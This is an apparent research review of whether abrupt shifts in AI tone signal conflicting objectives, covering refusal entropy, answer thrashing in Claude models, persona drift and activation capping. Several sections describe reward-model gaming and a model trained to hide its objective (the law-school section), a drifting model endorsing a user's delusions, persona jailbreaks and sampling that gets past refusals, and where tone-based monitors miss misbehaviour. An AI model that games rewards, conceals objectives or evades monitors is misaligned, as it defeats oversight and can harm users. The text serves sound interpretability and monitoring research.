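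The two groups overlapped considerably. Their means differed by about 1.0 standard deviation in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.6 in Llama-3.2-3B. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen harmful reply would have higher entropy than one from the other group about 76% of the time in the first model and 66% in the second. Entropy alone would therefore be a rather poor detector of harmful replies.

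Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to an internal conflict, triggered by jailbreaks, between well-trained refusals and unfamiliar harmful text. On their explanation, the signs of conflict appear in the replies that comply. This is a problem for the claim that sudden changes of tone are signs of conflict, because those replies need not contain a stock refusal or any change of tone.

At least part of the gap also has a simpler explanation. A refusal formula is short and familiar, while almost any other text, including harmless instructions, allows more choices at each word. To isolate the effect of conflict, researchers could compare harmful replies with harmless ones of similar length and format.

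The team then used low entropy as a reward. For each of 15,000 unlabelled prompts, the model wrote several replies, and training favoured those with the lowest average entropy. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate against 20 kinds of jailbreak rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. Rewarding low entropy evidently strengthens refusals that a model already tends to give. But in a model trained this way, a confident refusal is partly a product of the reward for confidence, so it is weaker evidence that nothing opposed the refusal.

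### The same refusals with very different entropy

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides the clearest test of what first-token entropy measures. Kim and Kim took four base models, which had learned to predict text but had not had chat training, and trained each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. In one version, the safety examples opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason, while in another they gave only the reason. They then measured the entropy of the first token on 250 harmful and 250 ordinary prompts.

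| Model | Harmful prompts, trained with formula | Harmful prompts, reason only | Ordinary prompts, trained with formula | Ordinary prompts, reason only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

On harmful prompts, the formula lowered Llama's first-token entropy from 1.11 to 0.04. Both versions of Llama complied with only 2% of the requests in the harmful set, and the rates for both versions of the other three models were between 0% and 4%, as judged by a larger model. Since the two versions refused about equally often, the difference in entropy came mostly from the wording. A model that has learned to explain the problem can begin a refusal in many ways, so its entropy is higher than that of a model that puts nearly all its probability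 on one learned opening, even when both are equally unlikely to comply.

These figures make it hard to use a confident stock refusal as evidence of conflict. If conflict means that probability is divided between refusing and answering, an entropy of 0.04 at the first token shows almost no division. Higher entropy isn't reliable evidence of conflict either, since the 1.11 in the other version of Llama doesn't show that the model was close to complying.

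Repeated sampling shows division between refusing and complying more directly because it sorts whole replies by outcome. Larsen found that most harmful requests drew consistent refusals. At temperature 0, where the software always picks the likeliest token, 5% to 12% of requests still received different verdicts across runs, partly because of noise in the judging. At temperature 1, the range was 12% to 24%. Stock refusals mostly came from requests whose outcome hardly varied.

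Higher temperatures produce replies that ordinary sampling rarely does. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 2,650 prompts. They recorded which prompts each model refused when it always took the most likely token, then sampled ten replies to each prompt at a temperature of 2. On average, 91.9% of the sampled replies to those refused prompts were still refusals, but between 14.5% and 38% of the prompts, depending on the model, drew at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal.

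An answer at high temperature shows only that the alternative had some probability, which may have been very small at normal settings. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become about 0.91 and 0.09, so the less likely answer appears about once in eleven replies instead of once in a hundred.

### The tokens before the switch

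Once a reply has reached "Sorry, but I can't", the next few words are nearly certain, so their entropy would be the same whether the choice to refuse was evenly balanced or one-sided. The tokens just before this phrase can be more informative, because the refusal is not yet settled. In Haiku's late refusal, for example, the chance of switching to a refusal was already about 30% in the middle of a sentence that the model went on to finish.

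A monitor could look for such moments by sampling new continuations from successive points in the text, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did with ten continuations after each sentence of reasoning. This method doesn't require access to activations, and it groups together continuations that are worded differently but have the same result. But ten samples are too few to reliably detect a weak competing tendency. If the chance of refusing is 5%, none of the ten continuations will be a refusal about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6).

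In reasoning models, the first token is a poor sign of whether the model will refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) used the logit lens, a method that converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word predictions, to follow refusal words and agreeable ones such as "Okay" through a model. In the deep layers, the agreeable words rose towards the top of the predictions and the refusal words fell, whether or not the model eventually refused. The model started its reasoning with "Okay" in either case, so a high probability of "Okay" would look like a confident decision to help, even in a reply that ended in a refusal.

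### Conflicts that the output does not show

A defender of the claim about tone can reply that all these output measurements may miss a conflict resolved in the earlier layers. If two tendencies compete there and one suppresses the other before the model computes any probabilities for the next token, the refusal would look completely confident despite the conflict.

The first word of a refusal can have low entropy even when the prompt also raises the score of a competing word. A model uses the softmax function to convert the scores of candidate tokens into probabilities, and with two candidates the probabilities depend only on the difference between their scores. Suppose one prompt adds 12 to the score of "Sorry" and 7 to the score of "They", while another adds 5 and 0. If the two words started with equal scores, "Sorry" leads by 5 in both cases, which gives it a probability of about 0.993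 and an entropy of 0.04 nats, although only the first prompt raised the score of "They".

Researchers have seen something like this in real models. In the GPT-2 experiment by Ortu and colleagues, the scores of both answers rose before one became higher than the other. Kompella and Mahajan found a closer parallel in refusals. They estimated how much each part of Sarvam-30B raised or lowered the score of the refusal token in replies that refused. In the final layer, the expert networks (specialised blocks that each process only some of the tokens) contributed +9.5 and attention contributed −8.9. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated model, the largest positive and negative contributions were +10.2 and −10.2.

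In Sarvam-30B, the final layer's attention had evidently been suppressing refusals. Halving its output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 1 of 35 harmless requests.

This opposition may not amount to a conflict between two objectives. Kompella and Mahajan did not show that attention was promoting a helpful answer or any other particular continuation, and it may have worked against the refusal token without favoring any alternative. Still, the finding shows that a model can refuse confidently despite strong opposition inside the network.

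Their experiments also show why a single token may reveal little about a reasoning model. Adding the harm direction once, at a middle layer, raised the refusal score, but the effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output. Adding it at every generated token produced refusals for 65% of harmful requests that the model had previously answered, and for 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same strength changed only about 13%. In this model the refusal built up over many tokens, so any conflict over it may also have been spread across the reasoning.

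### Where stock wording comes from

If stock refusals came only from safety training, they would at least be evidence that safety training affected the reply. Some of their wording clearly comes from that training. In the public safety dataset that Kim and Kim used, 1,922 of 2,163 responses combined a refusal with a reason.

Kim and Kim also showed that a model can learn to associate a stock refusal with a single word. They trained a version of Llama on safety examples that contained the stock refusal only when the request included the word "shoot". It then complied with 72% of harmless questions containing that word, such as ones about photography, compared with 88% for a version trained without the stock refusal. When they tied the refusal to other words instead, compliance on the "shoot" questions stayed between 88% and 90%. The pattern was less clear for "money", where compliance fell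 whichever word they chose. A learned association with a word can thus trigger a stock refusal even when the request involves no serious conflict between helping and preventing harm.

Some refusals appear before safety training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the chat models built from them. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%, while both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the refusal direction from the chat model also worked in the base model, which suggests that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism.

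However, a base model's training data may already contain text from chat assistants. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 appeared after ChatGPT, and their developers may have filtered the data or added synthetic text. LLaMA 1 7B is a better test because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. A commenter on the post reported that Pythia-12B, another early base model, refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt introduced a polite and helpful AI assistant, it refused all of them, often by claiming not to understand. The tendency to refuse can therefore come partly from ordinary text about how assistants behave, while the polished wording seems to come more from later training or from text by other chatbots.

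The wider style of chatbots may also have more than one source. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) compared how often 24 style markers, such as headings, bullet points and "delve into", appear in model output and in human text. Mahapatra found no statistically significant difference between four base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and concluded that instruction tuning does not make the style more extreme.

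The data do not support such a firm conclusion. The average overuse of the markers rose in three of the four pairs, including from 2.94 to 6.98 times the human rate in Mistral-7B and from 8.08 to 104.60 times in OLMo-1B. With only 24 markers and a few extreme values, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Most of the markers also have nothing to do with refusals, so the comparison provides little evidence about where refusal formulas come from.

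Mahapatra's explanation for the overuse is still relevant to changes of tone. Users mostly ask chatbots for explanations, which brings out a formal style, and some features of that style, such as headings, become more likely once they have appeared. A model could therefore settle into a stock register without any conflict between objectives. Mahapatra also found that sentences started with "However" about 3.3 times as often in model output as in the human texts, so the word that introduced Haiku's late refusal is common in output unrelated to refusals.

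## Trained habits that interrupt an answer: repeated wrong answers and unrequested advice

Trained habits other than refusal can also interrupt an answer. During the training of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic saw the model work out one answer to a problem but repeatedly write a different one, while its prose changed from calm working to exclamations. An experimental version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which researchers had trained to score well with a flawed grader, ended ordinary answers with unrequested advice. The first case gives fairly good support to the claim that a sudden change of tone is a sign of conflicting objectives, although the tone changed only after the conflict had begun. The second case may not involve a conflict.

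### A triangle with two areas

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which documents pre-release tests, includes excerpts from a case of what the company calls "answer thrashing". The model was calculating the area S of a triangle and had reached −½S = −12, which makes S equal to 24. It wrote 48 with a tick beside it, then checked the multiplication and got 24, but still gave 48 as its final answer.

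The prose was calm up to this point. The model then said that it kept writing 48 by accident, and it soon began to exclaim. It apologised for the confusion in standard assistant wording, wrote 48 again, and objected in capitals. Later it blamed a demon and then its fingers, and said it would give 48 in its response. The transcript ends with a tidy textbook solution that derives S = 24 but states the area as 48.

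The first and last wrong answers therefore both appeared in calmly written working. The exclamations came in between, once the model had started to comment on its mistake. A monitor that read only the final solution could find a contradiction in it, but no change of tone.

### How a wrong answer key can teach a habit

Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems whose answer key in training was wrong. In one such problem, the area of a triangle was 24, but training had rewarded the model more for answering 48.

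In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose that seven of eight attempts at the triangle end in 24 and one ends in 48. If the answer key wrongly lists 48, the one wrong attempt scores 1 and the other seven score 0, so the average is 0.125. A common method weights each attempt by its score minus the average, which gives the wrong attempt a weight of +0.875, making it more likely, and each correct attempt a weight of −0.125, making it less likely. After enough rounds, the model may write 48 whatever its working shows. On correctly marked problems, training rewards the model for writing the answer its working gives.

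These two tendencies favour different numbers at the words "the answer is", which fits the definition of internal conflict. Anthropic found evidence of the tendency to write 48 inside the model. An attribution graph for the answer "48" led back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Its description for one token of the problem statement included "the standard answer is 48".

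Both results suggest the model had memorised the wrong answer, and an arithmetic slip would not explain them. But they come from a single transcript, and an oracle's description can be only a plausible guess. Steering would be a stronger test, because if suppressing the "say 48" feature made the model write 24, that would show the feature was causing the error. Researchers could also change the measurements so that the correct area was 30. If the model still wrote 48, the new working could not have produced it.

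The tendency to write 48, like Haiku's tendency to finish its sentences, is a modest objective. Nobody intended it, and it may apply to only one problem. The triangle transcript therefore shows that a local habit can disrupt the tone of an answer, but not that broad aims such as helpfulness and safety are in conflict.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview broadened the explanation. Thrashing also occurred on variable names in code, so wrong answer keys could not account for every case. Anthropic now suggests that memorised sequences in general can cause it. For example, if a certain line of code often ends in "count" in the training data, a model might write "count" even when its own program needs "total". This would be a conflict between a plan and a habit of prediction, and it could occur even if no grader had rewarded the wrong word.

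Mythos Preview usually recovered from thrashing and gave the user a correct answer. Occasionally it returned an empty answer instead, such as a blank list. Someone who saw only the final output would miss most of these conflicts and might mistake an empty list for an ordinary failure.

### Emotion features and what they track

Anthropic found three emotion-related features that were active during thrashing in Opus 4.6. One represented panic and anxiety. Another represented self-deprecating remarks about errors, usually slips in speaking or typing, and was active in many of the transcripts. The third represented frustration and was active in only some transcripts. These labels do not show that the model feels anything.

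The feature for self-deprecating remarks suggests a simple explanation for the outbursts. People who notice themselves making the same typing error five times tend to write about it with exasperation, and the model, which reads its own earlier output as it writes, may have continued its text in that style. If so, the change of tone depended on the model detecting the error, and a memorised wrong answer that it never checked would produce no outburst. Nobody has reported how many wrong answer keys led to calm, confident mistakes, so we cannot tell from the triangle transcript how often this kind of conflict is visible.

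Similar outbursts occurred without two competing answers. When Opus 4.6 tried to evaluate an integral I, its algebra kept reducing to I = I. The model exclaimed in capitals at yet another tautology, then called the result amazing. The frustration feature was active too. A detector tuned to capitals and exclamation marks would flag both this transcript and the one about the triangle, although nothing in this one suggests a competing answer.

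Anthropic averaged the readings of emotion vectors over 40 examples of thrashing in Mythos Preview. Each vector is a direction associated with a particular emotion word. The readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer. They stayed high while the thrashing lasted and returned to normal when the model recovered. Readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" fell and rose again at the same points.

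In the triangle transcript, the first wrong answer came while the prose was still calm. If the averaged pattern also holds in single episodes, emotion readings could reveal trouble slightly before the tone does. We can't tell from an average over 40 episodes, because it may look smooth even when the individual readings are erratic. The reported jump also coincided with the first wrong answer, so the readings would give little warning of the error itself.

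The same kinds of readings also rose when a task was failing. In one transcript, a command-line tool returned no output, and Mythos Preview tried 847 times to work around this. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, the "desperate" reading rose gradually, and the model wrote code comments that described its own efforts as desperate. These readings therefore seem to track repeated failure, which can result from a broken tool as well as from internal conflict.

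The model's own explanations are not much more specific. In the triangle transcript, it correctly noticed that something kept changing its answer, but it attributed the changes to a demon. In an interview before release, one instance of Opus 4.6 described thrashing as a conflict "between what you compute and what you're compelled to do". This agrees with Anthropic's account, but the company had shown some of the interviewed instances its published principles for Claude or drafts of the system card, so the model may have been repeating what it had read.

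### How often it happens

Thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. Anthropic estimates that this rate was about 70% lower than Opus 4.6's, which implies a rate of about 0.03% for Opus 4.6 (0.01 / 0.3). The panic feature was active in about 0.5% of Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning episodes. At these rates, the feature would be active in about 50 of every 10,000 episodes, and thrashing would occur in about 3. Even if every case of thrashing activated the feature, thrashing would account for only about 3 of the 50.

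Thrashing seems to be rarer still in public use. Anthropic saw no such distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and doesn't expect much of it outside training. It also scores its models for "internal conflict" in simulated conversations, and Opus 4.6 scored lower than its predecessor. Another model assigns these scores by reading the transcripts, so a conflict that left no trace in the text would get a low score. The scores therefore cannot show whether conflicts usually leave a trace.

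Later system cards track two broader behaviours, changing an answer many times and expressing distress. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had been prone to long spells of anxious uncertainty in training. Claude Mythos 5 showed no such increase in uncertainty, but it was much more likely to have outbursts of frustration, often with swearing. This suggests that outbursts don't simply reflect indecision between answers, since the more indecisive model had fewer of them. Anthropic was still unsure of the root cause.

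In July, Anthropic published figures for Claude Opus 5. The share of training transcripts in which the model changed its answer at least ten times never exceeded 4%, whereas for Opus 4.8 it had passed 10% early in the later stages of training. The share with high expressed distress peaked at 0.2%, compared with 0.4% for Mythos 5.

One Opus 5 transcript closely resembles thrashing. While solving a probability problem, the model switched 30 times between 1/3 and 2/5, writing "ARGH" between switches. But it had found a defensible reading of the problem for each answer, while nothing in the triangle problem supported 48. The two answers were incompatible, so this may well have been an internal conflict, but both served the same objective of solving the problem correctly. A monitor that treated the outburst as a sign of competing objectives would be wrong about the cause.

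Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that responses in which Mythos 5.1 was highly uncertain and repeatedly changed its answer were three to five times as likely to express distress. Anthropic attributes only about 1% of the distress to broken or impossible tasks, and the rest arose on tasks that were difficult or hard to verify.

Distress is linked to indecision, but it would not be a good sign of it. At 4%, the highest level reported for Opus 5, 40 of 1,000 responses would contain repeated changes of answer. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate of any model measured. If 1% of the other 960 responses express distress, that is about 10 responses. At five times that rate, 2 of the 40 would also express distress. Only about one in six distressed responses would then contain repeated changes of answer. The 1% is invented, but the proportion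 would be the same for any other low rate.

### Law schools, then 9-1-1

Marks and colleagues built the second model in 2025 to test whether auditors could discover a hidden objective. They first taught it about supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors and to keep quiet about doing so. The model also exploited errors it had only been told about, which suggests it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models and not just separate habits.

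Lindsey and colleagues later examined the model's features. When a user asked about law schools, the model gave a neutral list and then abruptly told the user to call 9-1-1, the American emergency number, or to vote. The advice was fluent and familiar, like a public notice, but the register had shifted from listing to direct instruction. Unlike Opus 4.6, the model did not comment on the change.

The two pieces of advice appeared in 42% and 56% of 50 sampled replies. When the researchers inhibited the features linked to reward-model biases, the rates fell to 6% and 0%. The features therefore helped cause most of the advice. This result is stronger causal evidence than Anthropic has for the "say 48" feature.

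One of these bias features was active in all 100 dialogues, including those in which the model wrote nothing odd. An active feature therefore did not mean that the hidden objective was about to change the text, and it can't by itself explain why the advice came at the end of the list. A probe for the feature could reveal that the model had the objective, but could not identify the affected replies because it would flag every conversation.

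The objective could also affect an answer without changing its tone. When a question about food called for one word, the model answered "chocolate", which fit the question and was too short to show a shift in register. A reader would have reason to suspect the answer only if they knew what the model would normally say or saw chocolate turn up in many unrelated dishes.

### Conflict or addition

Whether the law-school reply involved internal conflict depends on what counts as incompatible. Asking whether one reply could satisfy both tendencies is a more useful test than comparing next words. Two different next words are not enough to show incompatibility, since "They" and "Just" in the padlock example both led to the same advice.

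By that test, the advice looks like an addition. The sentence about voting, which served the hidden objective, came after the list was complete. It made the reply less relevant but the list no worse. If so, the shift in register was a sign of a hidden objective but not of a conflict between objectives.

Conflict is more likely in the chocolate answer. A one-word reply can name only one ingredient, so "chocolate" had to replace whatever the model would otherwise have written. If another ingredient was also a strong candidate, the model's objectives conflicted without changing its tone. Its tone would then have changed where its objectives were compatible but not where they conflicted, which is the opposite of what the claim about tone predicts.

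The law-school reply could still reflect a conflict. Keeping to the point is part of being helpful, and training may have given the model a tendency to stop when the list was finished. The model had also learned to conceal its objective, which odd advice might reveal. However, not admitting to an objective when asked is different from avoiding behaviour that could reveal it, and the sampled replies don't show that a tendency to hide the objective was active when the list ended.

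The inhibition experiment shows what produced the advice, but not what the advice was competing with. If the altered replies stopped after the last law school, the advice was probably an addition, but if they regularly ended with something else, such as an offer to compare the schools, the advice had probably displaced it. Researchers could also measure how much probability the model assigns at the end of the list to stopping, ordinary follow-up and biased advice. A split among these would show that the outcome was open, though not by itself that objectives conflicted.

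A matched pair of prompts, like those in the forbidden-word experiment by Wang and colleagues, would be more decisive. One prompt could ask for only a list of law schools, and the other could ask for the same list but allow the model to add advice. Adding advice would break only the first instruction. Researchers could then look for features that lower the score of the advice only in the first case, and steer them to see whether the advice becomes more common. If it did, a tendency to obey the instruction was competing with the hidden objective. If no such features appeared and the advice was equally common after both prompts, addition would be the better description.

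### Stock advice as a trace of a hidden objective

A safety team may care more about finding a hidden objective than about whether it conflicts with anything. Unrequested stock advice can help reveal one, especially when the team samples the same prompt several times. At most 22 of the 50 law-school replies, or 44%, contained neither piece of advice. If that rate held, three fresh replies would all lack both pieces at most 9% of the time (0.44³ ≈ 0.09). The model's refusal to discuss its objective would not prevent this detection.

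The method works only if the team asks about a subject that brings out the habit and can tell that the advice is out of place. "Call 9-1-1" is sensible after a question about chest pain, and ordinary safety training also produces stock advice, such as the suggestion to see a counsellor in Haiku's refusals. A detector that searched for emergency numbers would therefore flag many appropriate replies. A better detector would compare how often the same advice appears across unrelated subjects, or in the same model before and after a stage of training. Neither comparison would detect the habit from a single answer of "chocolate", but counting ingredients over several hundred recipes might reveal the preference.

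## Changes of character: persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

A model can change from a careful assistant to a mystic, a villain or a devoted companion. Researchers can now track some of these changes in the model's activations. These measurements show that the character has changed, but not that two characters were competing when it did. Many of the changes also build up over several replies, so a detector of abrupt shifts could miss them.

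### Building and reading a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery or malice. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. To build a vector for impoliteness, researchers write pairs of system prompts, with instructions to be harsh in one and polite in the other. The model answers the same questions under both prompts, and a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for impoliteness. The vector is the average activation across all tokens of the impolite answers minus the same average for the polite ones. The refusal direction is also a difference between two averages.

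Weak examples can blur a persona vector, so *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) built its vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B using only pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50.

Projecting a new activation onto the vector gives a reading of the trait. Researchers can take this reading from the prompt, before the model writes anything, or from the reply. They often average it over a whole reply, which hides any change partway through. A reply with readings of 2 in its first half and 8 in its second has the same average as a reply with readings of 5 throughout.

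*Neural Transparency* (2025) tested readings taken from the prompt. Its system prompts asked for a trait at five levels of strength, and the readings rose roughly linearly with the level. This shows that the readings follow explicit requests, but a monitor must predict changes that nobody asked for, which is harder.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to build vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and steered the models with them. In Qwen3-8B, steering clearly strengthened 28 traits, and another 24 were already strong without it. The largest gains were in exaggerated or undesirable styles such as hyperbole and impoliteness. Default traits such as patience barely increased, but they already scored above 70 out of 100 and had little room to rise, so the result doesn't show that it is hard to steer the model away from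 its default character.

### From 275 roles to one axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the default character of three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model discarded answers that did not show the role, and the researchers averaged the activations from the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.

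They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the leading direction had fantastical characters at one end and roles such as evaluator and analyst at the other. The default assistant was almost at the evaluator and analyst end, only 0.03 away on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1.

The Assistant Axis is the average default activation minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. A high reading on this axis means the model is close to its default character, and a low one means it has moved away, though not which character it has moved towards. In Gemma, the role vectors were nearly identical before and after chat training, so the model probably learned most of these characters from ordinary text.

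Steering models away from the assistant end of the axis changed their voice. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally introduced itself as Qwen, a language model. With some steering it became Alex Carter, a developer with more than a decade of experience, and with stronger steering it said, "I pray to the god of the code". Strong steering also gave Gemma and Llama a mystical, theatrical style. The researchers produced these changes without a second objective, by pushing the models towards a different way of writing.

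### Conversations that moved the model

To see whether models drift without such a push, Lu and colleagues had three commercial models play the user in 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. Readings stayed in the assistant's usual range during coding conversations and mostly stayed there during writing ones. They fell much further when the user discussed emotional troubles or questioned the model about its own nature.

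In one conversation about consciousness, Qwen began cautiously with "I am not aware in the way you are". The simulated user kept pushing and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen eventually answered, "You're touching the edges of something real", and called the user a pioneer. In another conversation, Llama first said its goal was to provide assistance, later claimed a special bond with a lonely user, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

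The stock phrases appeared in the earlier, safer part of the conversation. The harm came later, in fluent, warm replies without those phrases. A monitor that looked for stock language would have flagged the safer replies instead of the harmful ones.

Lu and colleagues also tested what determined the reading by predicting it for each reply from the meaning of the user message just before. The messages accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in readings, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reading had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its earlier position. If so, a change of subject could quickly change the model's position.

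However, the content of a message is related to the kind of conversation it appears in. For example, a message about grief usually comes from a therapy-like conversation, where readings are low anyway, so this analysis can't fully separate the effect of the message from the effect of the conversation.

The readings partly predicted harmful behaviour. In a separate test, the model received a role to play in the first turn and a harmful question in the second. Lower readings in the first turn tended to go with a higher rate of harmful answers in the second (|r| = 0.39 to 0.52), so the first reading accounted for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Part of the reason is that distance from the assistant does not identify the new character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

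### Gradual drift and early drift

The average readings in therapy and philosophy conversations declined over the turns, but averages can make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose ten conversations each drop from 10 to 0 in a single turn, the first at turn one, the second at turn two and so on. Their average falls by 1 per turn. The individual case studies are better evidence of whether the change was gradual, and in several of them the reading fell slowly. Each point was still an average over a whole reply, so the curves don't show whether the voice changed abruptly within a reply.

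A detector that compares neighbouring replies can miss slow drift. If a formality score starts at 9 and falls by 0.5 with each reply, a detector that requires a drop of 2 between neighbours will never flag it. If the detector compared each reply with the first instead, it would flag the fifth.

That remedy fails if the change comes before the first measurement. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real sessions with coding agents, some of them thousands of steps long. They copied a session at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy so that the question did not affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

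After drifting, a model that would normally deny having a favourite programming language might name Python and explain why. On a scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), replies from one long session scored 0.72 points lower on average than replies after filler. Of 23 models given a representative session, 17 lost at least 0.30 points. The drift was often present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily afterwards, so a monitor would need to compare replies with a reference from a fresh conversation.

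Ding and colleagues measured only the text and did not assume that the model's internal character changed. Shuffled or unrelated coding sessions had a similar effect, which suggests that technical material in general changed the register. A preference for Python does not require competing objectives, so these cases look more like false alarms than evidence for the claim.

Models that talk to each other also drift. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates and mapped each reply to a point based on its meaning. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies started near those of other models and gradually moved to a region of their own. In mixed pairs, style passed from one model to the other, and partners of Claude Haiku picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation.

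Ko and Geiping also describe Anthropic's earlier finding that, in more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the text moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and very few different words. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerated the other's tone. That would change the tone dramatically without any conflict between objectives, but nobody has tested this explanation by examining the model's internals.

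### Limiting activations to a normal range

Lu and colleagues tested whether keeping the reading up would also prevent harmful behaviour. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation h only when its reading falls below a chosen floor τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. If the floor is 5 and the reading is 2, the minimum is −3, and the formula adds 3v to bring the reading up to 5. If the reading is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

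The researchers set the floor near the default assistant's average reading, so capping probably nudged many ordinary replies as well as unusual ones. Capping worked only when they applied it to several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. On 1,100 prompts that used a harmful persona to get round safety training, it cut harmful responses by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and they rose slightly under some settings.

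Many harmful responses remained. Without capping, these prompts had succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave rates of about 26% to 35%.

When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognised signs of serious distress. These replays show that the axis influenced behaviour and wasn't just correlated with it. They don't show that capping resolved a conflict between objectives, because it could also have worked by keeping the model in one character.

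In one conversation, capping also improved Qwen's behavior without removing its persona. The prompt told Qwen to be a broker of inside information. With capping, Qwen still accepted the role, but it offered legal alternatives or refused. A monitor that checked only the persona could have missed the improvement.

### Returning to the assistant's voice

The uncapped version of the broker conversation is the best evidence about how the default character returns. Qwen's reading began low, fell further when the user asked about the broker's background, and rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After several requests for explanations, the reading was back in the assistant's range. Qwen had consistently answered earlier harmful questions, but it then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the sampled replies.

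Lu and colleagues describe this as an "Assistant attractor", a state to which the model tends to return. But in this example ordinary questions brought the model back, and the researchers did not test whether it would have returned without them. The even split over the passport suggests that refusing and answering were both real possibilities. To show that the broker character was competing with the assistant, the researchers would also have needed to measure the broker character and run a steering test.

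An abrupt return has simpler explanations too. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and demonstrated the expected style. This restored the assistant's register in nearly all the models they measured. But control exchanges suggested that the effect was a general reset of register, so the identity reminder may not have mattered much.

A model can also drift away from a style that a user requested. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work in which models gradually stopped following users' instructions and returned to their default patterns. One proposed cause is that the instructions receive less attention as the conversation grows. If a user asks for pirate slang and the model later resumes its usual "Great question!", the instruction may just have less influence by then. Something may also be pulling the model back towards its default,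 but boilerplate alone is poor evidence of that.

### Models that became broadly misaligned

Training can change a model's character more permanently. In emergent misalignment, narrow training on material such as insecure code or bad medical advice leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. According to Lu and colleagues, the 2025 work on persona vectors showed that these vectors can detect changes caused by fine-tuning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues examined the changes in OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

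The researchers compared the model's features before and after training on bad advice, then amplified or suppressed those whose activity had increased most. One feature, called the "toxic persona", was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o talk like a comically evil character, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made their responses less harmful. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

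A model's tone did not reliably show how misaligned it was. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, but had slightly lower misalignment scores. Part of the difference in scores may come from the scoring method, which counted absurd answers as incoherent. Even so, a monitor that checked for a villainous tone would have been least useful for the models whose bad advice sounded normal.

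The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before tests of the model's answers found any misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones. However, the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and a feature chosen for one kind could miss another.

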